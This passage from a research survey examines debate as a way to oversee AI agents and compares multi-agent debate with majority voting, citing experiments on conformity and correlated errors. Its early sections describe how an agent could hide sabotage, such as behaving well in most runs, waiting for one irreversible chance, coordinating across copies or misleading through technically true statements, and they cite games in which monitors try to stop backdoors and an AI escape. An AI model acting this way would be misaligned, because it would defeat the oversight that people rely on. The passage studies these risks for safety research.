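Suppose again that people trust any study with a large sample, so Alice can support a false claim with bad studies. Irving's rule lets Bob mark certain questions, such as all those about large studies, and replace the human's answer to any marked question that comes up in the debate with whatever answer he likes. His marks may cover at most a fraction ε of the distribution, so he can't overrule everything. If ε is 1%, Alice can win only with an argument that would hold up even if any 1% of the human answers were wrong, so she needs support besides the large studies. This result holds for debaters with unlimited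 computing power, and Irving isn't sure how much of it would hold for realistic ones.

The proposal doesn't specify which distribution of questions to use. People might be right about 99% of the questions they normally face and still be wrong about most of the questions that trained debaters steer the debate towards. A developer can see which questions come up in debates, but that doesn't show how often people answer them correctly.

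In practice, Bob's marks could also cover so many possible questions that he can't write them all down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate, called Cliff, and asking Cliff about each question separately. The developer would reset Cliff each time and test him on sample questions to check that he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance.

A commenter asked how anyone could choose ε when there are no true answers to compare with the human ones. One reply was that teams of experts with more time could sometimes give better answers. Otherwise, a developer could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its intended work, then lower it slightly. The level of protection would then depend on how high ε can go before progress stops, rather than on how often people are wrong. The commenter also pointed out that all the questions on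 a narrow topic might make up less than ε of the distribution. Bob could then overrule every one of them, and Alice could never win.

### Why a single error must do little harm

Debate training can at best limit how often the agent is wrong. Once in use, the agent will meet situations that didn't come up in training, and it may have behaved well only because it was being trained. Buhl and colleagues therefore want training to continue during use. Debates would assess every answer and action, and the developer would regularly update the model with the same kind of reward as before. The agent's finished paper would get a stricter check. A specially trained version of the model would debate it several times, and developers would use the paper only if it passed every time.

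This works only in a low-stakes setting, which Paul Christiano defined in 2021 as one where a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. Let ρ be the most harm that one decision can do and k the number of decisions between updates. Then ρk is roughly the most harm the agent can do before training corrects it, and it has to be small compared with everything at stake. If debate leaves a fraction ε′ of decisions wrong even after training, the total loss over T decisions grows no faster than

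ρk√T + ρε′T

The first term is the harm from correcting the agent late. It grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so if T increases a hundredfold, this harm per decision falls to a tenth of what it was. The second term is the harm from errors that debate never removes, which stays the same per decision. If ε′ is 1%, one decision in 100 may continue to do its full harm. A company might accept that if each error wastes only an afternoon.

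If one decision could cause a catastrophe, ρ would be as large as everything at stake, and the next update would come too late to prevent the harm. An agent could act well in a million debates while waiting for one chance to do irreversible harm, and its error rate would still be very low.

Buhl and colleagues argue that sabotaging a paper without being caught would take many bad actions. They treat the agent's errors as if the agent had chosen them to do as much harm as possible. The limit on bad actions has to hold within each run, not just on average. Suppose that sabotage takes 50 bad actions, and that the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, of which an average of 1%, or ten, are bad. The agent could have that average by behaving perfectly in four runs and taking 50 bad actions in the fifth, which is enough for sabotage.

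Resetting the data centre should stop the agent from building up sabotage over several runs, but copies of one model might coordinate without communicating. The agent could also gradually mislead people with statements that are technically true. Holland, Zhu and Xue found in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) that honest play in a debate does not necessarily rule out other unwanted behaviour.

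Three of the sketch's four authors later co-wrote *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which casts doubt on whether AI research is low-stakes. The paper considers agents whose research helps a company decide whether its next model is safe. If the assessment is wrong, the company could deploy a dangerous model before anyone notices the error.

The assessment could be wrong even if the agent reported each result accurately. Suppose ten papers each indicate that the next model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but it could be as high as 10% if they all rely on the same assumption about how models behave. Bowkis and colleagues think that existing debate protocols have no satisfactory way to combine such evidence.

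For high-stakes uses, Buhl and colleagues suggest having the agent propose many possible actions and debating them before it takes any. They think this could reduce the harm but not remove the problem, and they are far from confident that it would work. The later proofs and training experiments concern the debate itself, so they mostly do not address the claims about continued training and low stakes.

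### Larger gaps in ability

The sketch assumes an agent that isn't extremely superhuman. To supervise much stronger systems, a company might use each model it trusts to oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee the next. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often such a chain would succeed. Every step has to work, so a chain of three steps that each succeed 90% of the time succeeds only 73% of the time.

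Engels and colleagues used four games in which one model acts as an overseer and another tries to defeat it. They measured each model's general ability by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' replies. These scores are Elo ratings, and a 400-point lead means winning about 91% of comparisons. They also calculated separate Elo ratings for each model as overseer and as opponent in each game. They fitted lines relating these ratings to general ability, then used the lines to estimate how likely the best chain is to succeed across a given gap.

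| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the one hidden enemy among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right answer after three rounds | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer detects harmful behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Success generally declines as the gap grows. Debate's higher success rate is misleading, because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. Engels and colleagues say this is why the estimate for debate levels off near 50%. More encouragingly, judges improved with general ability on three of the four sets of questions. Debaters' ratings stayed flat on those three, presumably because their opponents improved too. Neither judges nor debaters improved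 much on the fourth.

The 400-point figure is also an extrapolation. The models in the study scored between 1103 and 1377 on Chatbot Arena, a range of only 274 points, and the estimates depend on the fitted lines continuing unchanged for stronger models. Each set of debate questions also had just 20 items.

These games differ greatly from the situation of the agent in the safety case. Engels and colleagues told models to deceive but did not train them to do so, and a model that role-plays an escape may be unable to carry one out. The calculation treats the steps in a chain as independent, but in a real chain a mistake at one step could make later mistakes more likely. Their debate game also assumes that the debaters actually oppose each other, and a developer would need an exploration guarantee to establish that.

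## Debate among agents compared with a majority vote

The main alternative to multi-agent debate is a majority vote among agents that never read one another's work. Such a vote takes little compute and is surprisingly hard to outperform.

### The original protocols

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, described the procedure that most later work follows:

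1. Several copies of a model answer the question independently.
2. Each copy reads the others' answers and reasoning and writes an updated answer.
3. The copies repeat step 2 for a set number of rounds. By then they usually agree, and if they don't, the most common answer wins.

In one example, a treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent correctly counted 595 gems. The other made a mistake in its algebra and guessed 225. After reading the correct solution, it corrected the number of rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. It reached 595 a round later.

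Du and colleagues used the version of ChatGPT available in 2023, mostly with three agents and two rounds.

| Task | One answer | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0% | 69.0% | 81.8% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 77.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| Biographies of computer scientists | 66.0% | not tested | 73.8% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 63.9% | not tested | 71.1% |

These results made the method popular, but they are weak evidence that discussion beats voting. The vote apparently counted three answers, while the debaters wrote at least six. Each figure for grade-school mathematics also has a margin of error of about four points, as large as debate's lead over the vote. In some cases, every agent started with a wrong answer and the group still ended with the right one. These cases are more interesting because a vote on the first answers could not have produced the right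 answer.

*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of 141 studies, found that later researchers mostly kept the format in which agents all read one another's full answers and then vote, and that they did so by convention rather than by comparing alternatives.

Liang, He and colleagues (2023) noticed that a model asked to reflect on its own answer tends to stick to it, even when the answer is wrong. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, they gave the agents opposed roles. One debater proposes an answer, a second is told to disagree, and a third model decides after each round whether the debate has produced a solution. If it hasn't by the last round, the third model extracts an answer from the transcript. This resembles judged debate, except that the deciding model is usually as strong as the debaters.

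A circle that rolls once around another circle with three times its radius turns four times. It is easy to answer three, the ratio of the circumferences, but the second debater pointed out that the small circle makes one more turn by travelling around the large one. On 200 questions with traps of this kind, GPT-3.5 scored 26.0% alone, 29.5% with a majority vote and 37.0% with debate, while GPT-4 scored 51.0% alone. Later tests favoured cooperative debate. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that the cooperative method of Du and colleagues beat single agents on most datasets, while adversarial debate often did worse than a single agent.

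### What a vote achieves

Suppose three agents each have a 70% chance of being right, choose between two answers, and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three are, or if exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

Voting therefore raises accuracy from 70% to 78.4%, and it reaches 83.7% with five agents and 90.1% with nine. Voting lowers accuracy when agents are usually wrong. Three agents that are each right 40% of the time have a correct majority only 35.2% of the time.

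A large vote picks whichever answer the model gives most often, right or wrong. With more than two possible answers, the right one can win even if the model gives it less than half the time. For example, if a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, a large enough vote will almost always pick the right one. Real models tend to make the same mistakes, so voting helps less in practice than this arithmetic suggests.

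*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effect of voting from the effect of discussion by counting the votes of five agents before they read one another's answers. The experiments used seven sets of questions and two small open models.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote among five, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
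| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Debate scored lower than the vote and took more computation, since the vote used answers that the debaters had to write anyway. With Qwen, the whole difference came from simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%, the opposite of what Du and colleagues had found. On the other six tasks, debate averaged 73.4% and voting 73.2%. With Llama, voting led by about 2.5 points even without arithmetic.

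A model with 32 billion parameters scored about 94% on grade-school mathematics with either debate or a majority vote. Debate did slightly better on medical questions when the agents were told to play different specialists, scoring 84.2% against 82.4% for voting.

### Why discussion can leave the average unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a simple model of how agents change their beliefs. Suppose each of five agents starts with 7 points for the right answer and 3 for a wrong one, and gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the points. Each agent then reads all five answers, including its own, and adds one point to an answer for each agent that gave it. If four agents are right, each agent's belief in the right answer rises from 70% to 11/15, or 73%. If only two are right, it falls to 9/15, or 60%. The expected number of right answers is 3.5, so on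 average the belief stays at 10.5/15, or 70%.

Choi and colleagues proved that if an agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the agents it reads, that belief is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. This condition always holds for identical agents that all read one another. The result is closely related to Pólya's urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of each colour changes at random, but it is not expected to rise or fall.

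Even if the average belief doesn't change, the vote can get worse. Suppose three agents have answered A, A and B, where A is right, and each now copies one of the three answers at random. Each picks A with a probability of two thirds, so A's expected share is still two thirds. But A had a certain majority before, and now it keeps that majority only if at least two agents pick it:

3 × (2/3)² × (1/3) + (2/3)³ = 20/27

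That is about 74%. If the agents keep copying, they will eventually all agree, and one time in three they will agree on B.

When three agents each start out right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time before any copying, 71.9% after one round, and eventually 70%, the same as a single agent. The vote loses less accuracy in Choi and colleagues' own model, because agents add to their beliefs instead of replacing them. With five agents and the points given above, the vote's accuracy falls from 83.7% to about 82.6% after one round. In both models, agents that have read the same answers no longer make independent mistakes.

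### What breaks the result

The theorem treats each answer only as a vote. A right answer has no more influence than a wrong one, and no agent can notice a faulty step. The agent that miscounted the gems did better than the theorem assumes, because it read a good solution and adopted it.

Suppose a right answer is twice as likely to be copied as a wrong one. Each agent then picks the right answer with probability 4/5 when two of the three agents are right, and 1/2 when one is. After one round of discussion, the vote is right 83.3% of the time, up from 78.4% before it. But the agents have written six answers by then, and a vote among only five independent answers would have been right 83.7% of the time. Agents therefore have to be quite good at recognising the right answer before discussion improves on a vote among the same number of independent answers.

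The average accuracy of the agents Choi and colleagues tested stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. *Multi-agent debate for LLM judges with adaptive stability detection* (2025) proves that debate can beat a vote under different assumptions, which Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*. The result holds if at least one agent starts with an answer that fits the truth better than any alternative, and the others weigh what they read accordingly. The two theories differ on what agents get from reading an answer, and only experiments can settle that question.

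Choi and colleagues tried to bias debate towards correct answers. Qwen's average rose to about 82% when they fixed each agent's answer as soon as it was right, but this requires knowing the right answers. They also tested two practical methods that used the majority's answer instead. In one, an agent kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In the other, it adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both methods raised Qwen's average after two rounds of debate from about 73% to 76%, slightly below the 76.9% it reached by voting without debate.

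Calibrated confidence is a more promising way to break the symmetry. An agent is calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it says it is 80% sure. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved that the expected belief in the right answer rises if more confident answers are more often right and agents give them more weight. They trained models of seven and eight billion parameters to state their confidence from 0 to 10 and to consider their peers' confidence. They also varied the starting answers by sampling ten and choosing the five that differed most. With Qwen, this selection raised the chance that at least one of the five was right from 79% to 91%.

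Across the eight sets of results that Zhu and colleagues report, the two changes together beat a majority vote by about 2.4 points with Qwen and 2.5 with Llama. Similar training with varied starting answers but no reward for calibration gained only 0.5 and 1.2 points, so confidence seems to matter. But the full method needed extra training, extra samples and five rounds of debate, and they did not give the vote the same compute. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) comes closer to a fair test of a related idea. Its debaters use confidence estimates and a memory of past experience, and with nine answers per question they beat a majority vote over nine answers on all three models tested.

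Debate could also help if the agents knew different things. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proves that when all the agents get the same prompt, their messages can't contain any information about the answer that wasn't already in the prompt. Discussion can still help them use that information better, but so can more samples or longer reasoning. Splitting the evidence between agents removes this limit but doesn't guarantee a gain. On a four-choice test with the evidence split this way, the paper's debaters did worse than guessing.

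### Comparisons at equal cost

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the size of a fair vote that includes the cost of reading peers' answers. If K agents answer T times each, counting the first answer, and read one another's latest answers before each revision, the same number of tokens would pay for

KT + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

independent answers, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in a single call. If the question and the answer are equally long, r is one half, and three agents that answer once and revise twice should face a vote among 15 rather than nine. (This treats reading a token as being as expensive as writing one, although developers usually pay less for reading.)

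*Think More or Read More?* (2026) draws a similar conclusion for a fixed token budget. Tokens that an agent uses to read its peers' answers are not available for its own reasoning, so debate can do better only if those answers let the agent do something that more reasoning would not.

If a majority vote does as well as a debate with less compute, the discussion wasn't worth the extra compute. But to show that discussion helps, a debate has to beat a vote that used at least as much compute.

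In *Should we be going MAD?*, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) compared a range of debate and prompting methods and found that debate did not reliably beat self-consistency. Debate's results depended heavily on its settings, and it could beat every other method they tried after they adjusted how readily the agents agreed with one another. In *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) objected that researchers often compare new debate methods only with a single direct answer.

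In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit of nine studies, debate beat a vote among sampled answers in 21% of the comparisons from Smit and colleagues and 19% of those from Zhang and colleagues, although Zhang and colleagues did not report matched tokens or costs. The audit included 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system had beaten a single answer and which could be repeated against a vote. The advantage disappeared in 53 of them. On average, multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points below the votes and other budget-matched baselines.

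*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) found the same pattern in 23 small models. Three agents debating for three rounds beat a single agent by 3.3 points on grade-school mathematics and 6.6 points on MMLU, but did no better than a vote among nine independent answers. Nearly all the benefit of discussion came from the first exchange. In ten mixed teams, accuracy was 84.6% after one round and 87.2% after two, then stayed level through the fifth.

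Some of debate's benefit may come from giving agents a second attempt rather than from letting them read their peers' answers. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared debate among identical agents, each with seven or eight billion parameters, with having each agent revise its own answer alone. Accuracy in debate was similar or worse, and debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens.

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich and colleagues, 2026) is the exception in the audit. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten choices per question, debate beat self-consistency by 1.3 points at an equal budget. Mixture-of-agents, in which a model reads several answers and combines them into a new one, beat it by 2.7 points. As the budget grew, the multi-agent methods kept improving after self-consistency had stopped, especially on complicated tasks. Wunderlich and colleagues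 used a model with 70 billion parameters and measured cost as time per task. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counted tokens on the same benchmark with a different model and found debate 1.5 points behind self-consistency. Both differences between debate and self-consistency are small, and either the model or the measure of cost could explain why the two results disagree.

*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) compared a majority vote with a debate, limiting each to 960 tokens of output per question. The vote used three answers. In the debate, two agents answered, replied to each other and made closing statements, and a moderator gave the verdict. The questions came from MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several passages, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

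| Questions | Model | One answer | Vote among three | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7% | 40.3% | 43.7% |
| MuSiQue | Ministral 3 8B | 48.3% | 49.0% | 47.0% |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 81.3% | 83.3% | 60.7% |
| GSM8K | Ministral 3 8B | 90.7% | 74.7% | 79.3% |

Debate came first only for Llama on MuSiQue, where it used more tokens than the vote under the same limit. The median debate on MuSiQue used 422 to 518 tokens, depending on the model, and the median vote used 26 to 117. Two other figures in the table may not measure the methods fairly. A randomness setting that produced nonsensical arithmetic probably lowered Ministral's voting score on GSM8K. Llama's debaters had only 192 tokens each for their first answers, which may be too few to work through a mathematics problem.

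Most of these comparisons used small open models or models that are now out of date. The comparisons are good evidence against assuming that discussion helps, but they don't measure how well the strongest current models recognise a better argument.

### Debating only when agents are unsure

The averages don't show how many answers debate changed. On MuSiQue, Llama's debates corrected 47 of the vote's wrong answers and made 37 of its right answers wrong. A system that always chose correctly between voting and debating would have scored 56.0%, compared with 43.7% for always debating. Hu and colleagues tested whether disagreement among the first three answers could guide that choice.

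| First three answers | Questions | Vote right | Debate right | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 127 | 52% | 51% | 17 | 18 |
| Two the same | 99 | 43% | 40% | 14 | 17 |
| All different | 74 | 16% | 35% | 16 | 2 |

Debating only when all three answers differed raised accuracy to 45.0% for Llama and 50.7% for Ministral, gains of 1.3 and 1.7 points over the best single method. Neither gain was statistically significant. Debate seldom does harm when all the answers differ, largely because the vote is seldom right in those cases. The rule also misses 31 of the 47 errors that debate could have corrected. Hu and colleagues describe the vote as unanimous in these 31 cases, but by their own breakdown it was unanimous in only 17. When three samples agree on a wrong answer, nothing in the vote indicates that a debate is needed.

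Yoa and colleagues use a different signal, the probabilities that the model assigned to the words as it wrote its answer. One agent, the leader, answers alone, and the system stops if those probabilities are high enough. Otherwise, a second agent challenges the answer and the leader revises it. If the leader is still unsure, it can consult another agent and finally an expert. The table shows the results with Gemini 2.0 Flash on 500 competition mathematics problems.

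| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 80.0% | 700 |
| Vote among seven | 86.4% | 5,200 |
| Debate among three | 74.8% | 11,800 |
| Consulting others only when unsure | 87.2% | 1,100 |
| Five runs of that method, then a vote | 88.0% | 5,400 |

The selective method's 0.8-point lead over the vote amounts to four problems, so its main advantage is that it used fewer tokens, about a fifth as many as the vote and less than a tenth as many as the debate. On difficult science questions, it also scored 65.2%, compared with 62.7% for the vote. Some of the figures may be unreliable, though. GPT-4.1 mini alone scored 73.0% on the 500 problems, which vary in difficulty, but 79.8% on a set containing only the hardest ones. Scoring errors might explain this.

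Like the voting rule, the method also misses some wrong answers. Across both models, answers in the highest confidence group were right 85.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% in the lowest. The other 14.5% of answers in the highest group were wrong, and the system would usually accept them without further consultation.

### Overturning the majority

Another option is to keep the agents the same and count their answers differently. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three models from different companies debate 1,754 questions for two rounds. The debates ended in a two-to-one split on 686 questions, and the lone agent was right in 175 of them, or about a quarter. The majority was right on 74.3% of all questions. Siding with the lone agent in only those 175 cases would have raised this to 84.3%.

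He and colleagues trained a small statistical classifier to decide when to side with the minority. It used 22 features of the debate, such as how often each agent changed its position, whether it introduced new arguments, and how many others endorsed its reasoning. The classifier overturned 48 majorities, 39 of them correctly, and raised accuracy by 1.71 percentage points. When GPT-4o judged the same debates instead, it corrected more errors (70) but changed 94 right answers to wrong ones, so accuracy fell by 1.37 percentage points. The researchers think GPT-4o had the same blind spots as the debaters.

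The classifier needs past debates with known answers. The gain of 1.71 points is probably too high, because He and colleagues chose a separate cut-off for each set of questions using the same predictions they then used to score the method. With one cut-off for all the sets, the gain was 1.08 points.

Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, overturned majorities without debate or known answers. They sampled 128 answers to each question from a model with 1.7 billion parameters and divided them into 16 groups of eight. Each group voted for its most common answer. A group whose members mostly agreed kept most of its vote, while a divided group passed most of its vote to groups with similar reasoning. On one philosophy question, ten groups chose a wrong answer and six chose the right one, but the ten were more divided, and enough of their votes moved to reverse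 the result.

On the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, this raised accuracy from 40.7% to 42.2%. Accuracy would have been 44.7% if the right answer had been chosen whenever any of the 16 groups found it. Sakai and colleagues tried several ways of deciding which groups should receive the redirected votes, but the whole gain came from how much of its own vote each group kept.

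## Conformity and shared errors among debating agents

Suppose one of the three coding agents has correctly identified the library version used in production. It might drop the point after reading answers from two peers that relied on incorrect documentation. This would be conformity if it changed its answer only because the other two agreed. If all three agents had relied on the documentation, they would share the same error and none would dispute it. Telling agents to keep their answers when their peers disagree might reduce conformity, but it wouldn't correct a shared error.

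### Right answers lost in discussion

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, ran Du and colleagues' protocol with teams of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B. The table shows the accuracy of the majority vote before discussion and after two rounds for five of their ten teams. CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

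| Team | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

Discussion made the vote worse for all ten teams on CommonsenseQA, for seven on MMLU and for four on GSM8K. The average loss was 3.4 points on each of the first two tests, and the average gain on GSM8K was 0.3 points. One CommonsenseQA question asks what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing, and the options include "wearing out" and "falling apart". An agent can check arithmetic for itself, but it may have little besides its peers' opinions to help it answer a question like this.

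Agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. That alone is weak evidence of conformity, because most teams started with more right answers than wrong ones, so there were more right answers to change. Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no peer shared it, but disagreement from two peers is also some evidence of a mistake. Telling agents that they would earn a payoff only for right answers did not reduce the changes from right to wrong.

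Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, looked at questions on which the agents disagreed at first and at least one was right. On CommonsenseQA, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B failed to agree on the right answer in 86% of these cases. With three agents, the failure rate was 43% to 52%, depending on the models. These figures overstate conformity because they also include debates that ended in disagreement.

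Yao and colleagues then had GPT-5-mini score how much each agent echoed its peers without reasoning independently. These scores had a correlation of 0.90 with how often agents abandoned correct answers. Part of this correlation may come from the scoring method, since the instructions counted changing an answer to match others as a sign of echoing.

Yao and colleagues also gave agents instructions at eight levels, from a "troublemaker" who readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" who puts harmony first. Two copies of Qwen3 32B scored lowest on CommonsenseQA, at 81.98%, when both were peacemakers. They recommend mixing troublemakers and peacemakers, but the best of 45 combinations reached only 83.87%, compared with 83.62% without the instructions and 85.50% for a single Qwen model.

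### Changing an answer without any peers

An agent may also change its answer just because someone asks again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro and disagreed on about a fifth of them. Each copy then answered the disputed questions again under three separate conditions: after reconsidering alone, after seeing only its peers' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning.

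Agents changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone. Without this control, an experimenter would have attributed many of those changes to peer influence. The rate ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus.

Agents kept the other 3,277 answers when they reconsidered alone, but switched 960 of them (29%) to a peer's answer when they could see their peers' choices. They saw none of their peers' reasoning, so these changes are close to pure conformity. The agents changed 295 of 1,466 right answers to wrong ones (20%) and corrected 349 of 1,811 wrong answers (19%). The other 316 changes replaced one wrong answer with another.

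About half of the agents with wrong answers had no peer with the right one, so Hao and colleagues compared agents that could have been corrected with agents that could have been misled. They also adjusted for how many peers supported each agent's first answer. Agents adopted a right answer about 33% of the time and gave one up about 24% of the time. Agents therefore somewhat favored right answers over wrong ones, which the theorem of Choi and colleagues leaves out.

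| Stage | Individual accuracy, disputed questions | Majority vote, all questions |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | 36.9% | 76.2% |
| After reconsidering alone | 42.2% | 77.4% |
| After seeing peers' answers | 44.5% | 77.2% |
| After seeing answers and reasoning | 45.9% | 77.4% |

Reading the peers' reasoning made individual agents more accurate but did not improve the majority vote. Compared with reconsidering alone, it corrected the majority's answer on 107 questions, made it wrong on another 107, and used 57% more tokens. This may be because agents mainly adopted right answers that already had support. When Hao and colleagues controlled how many of an agent's four peers were right, the agent ended with the right answer 14.0% of the time with one correct peer, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. Persuasion worked best in cases where a vote would usually have succeeded without discussion.

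One intervention made agents less likely to adopt their peers' answers, but it blocked helpful changes as well as harmful ones and did not measurably improve accuracy. Agents need some way to tell which peers to trust. One possible signal is the word probabilities that Yoa and colleagues used to decide when an agent should consult others. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, June 2026) tested this signal in debates about how to grade essays. One copy of GPT-4o-mini argued for a range of scores, another criticised the argument, and GPT-5-mini rated the reasoning of both.

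Given two responses from the agent making the case, one with a critical failure such as invented evidence and one without, the signal would pick out the faulty response 80% of the time. For two such responses from the critic, it would do so 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both figures are probably too high, because Keramati and colleagues tried many versions of the signal and reported the strongest. They did not measure whether agents changed their answers. Still, a system that weights agents by confidence might misjudge objections in particular, which a lone dissenter depends on.

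### Changing what agents say but not what they choose

By contrast, Qian reported in September 2026 that agents rarely changed their answers during debate, although the tone of their replies affected how much agreement they reported. Groups of two or three recent models debated 50 survey questions on political and social issues, such as whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. For each reply, Qian told the agent to seek common ground (friendly) or stress-test the other position (hostile), or gave no instruction about tone. Agents reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of friendly replies, depending on the group, but in only 9.5% to 19.3% of hostile ones. They chose the same option before and after the debate in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons.

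Qian also secretly instructed some agents to oppose whatever their partner had said. The share of the partners' replies that reported strong agreement fell from 50.0% to 6.3%, but the partners changed their chosen option in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in ordinary debates.

These were opinion questions with no right answer, so a peer could not point to a miscalculation, and an agent that kept its opinion was not making a mistake. The agents seem to have agreed on many questions from the start, since they reported strong agreement in about two thirds or more of replies even without an instruction about tone. Yao and colleagues and Hao and colleagues, by contrast, measured changes only where agents disagreed. In Qian's two-member debates, an agent that strongly agreed with an objection changed its option 55% to 100% of the time, although each type of group had only 16 to 20 such turns.

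The instructions differed too. Wynn and colleagues asked agents to update their answers using their peers' reasoning as advice, while Qian's agents mainly had to reply to a peer. Wording can matter a good deal. In a separate test by Hao and colleagues, agents changed 8.8% of their answers when simply asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. Qian's models were also newer, and the experiments differ in too many ways to say which difference matters most. The same agents could plausibly hold on to a shared opinion but give way easily on a disputed fact.

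Qian's explanation is that agents with the same prompt and nearly the same knowledge seldom give one another new information. On factual questions, such agents are also likely to make the same mistakes.

### What shared errors cost

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' mistakes overlap beyond what chance would produce. If two models are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, they will be both right or both wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. If the observed figure is 91%, the models are halfway between chance and complete overlap:

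(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

Goel and colleagues refined this measure to distinguish between different wrong answers and to use the probability that a model gives each option. They compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend, and finds that models agree more often on wrong answers if they share a developer or an architecture.

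Similarity also affects judges, which are unlikely to detect errors that they would make themselves. Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% versus 41%). In general, judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy.

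The cost to a vote follows from a standard formula. If the errors of n voters have an average correlation of ρ, the vote is worth only as much as one among

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent voters, in the sense that the share of right votes has the same variance. Five jurors at ρ = 0.95 count as 5/4.8, or about 1.04 independent ones. However many jurors a developer adds, the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ.

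Correlations this high occur in practice. In their July 2026 audit, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang asked each model several times which of two responses was better. The correlation between a model's errors was 0.944 to 0.972 in the Qwen3 family and 0.664 to 0.706 in the MiniMax family. These figures don't measure how alike different models are. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found correlations of 0.80 among repeated answers from one strong model and 0.42 among six different models of similar accuracy.

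| Correlation | Typical of | Five voters count as | Accuracy of the vote if each is right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent voters | 5 | 83.7% |
| 0.42 | Different models of similar accuracy | 1.87 | 72.7% |
| 0.70 | Repeated MiniMax verdicts | 1.32 | 70.6% |
| 0.80 | Repeated answers from one strong model | 1.19 | 70.2% |
| 0.95 | Repeated Qwen3 verdicts | 1.04 | 70.0% |

The last column assumes two possible answers and uses Yang and colleagues' statistical model, in which a voter's chance of being right varies from question to question. This model predicted the accuracy of their repeated-verdict juries to within two percentage points. Predictions that treated errors as independent were typically off by eight or nine points.

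An average correlation doesn't show whether anyone on a team has the right answer. Suppose two teams, each made up of three models (A, B and C), answer four questions.

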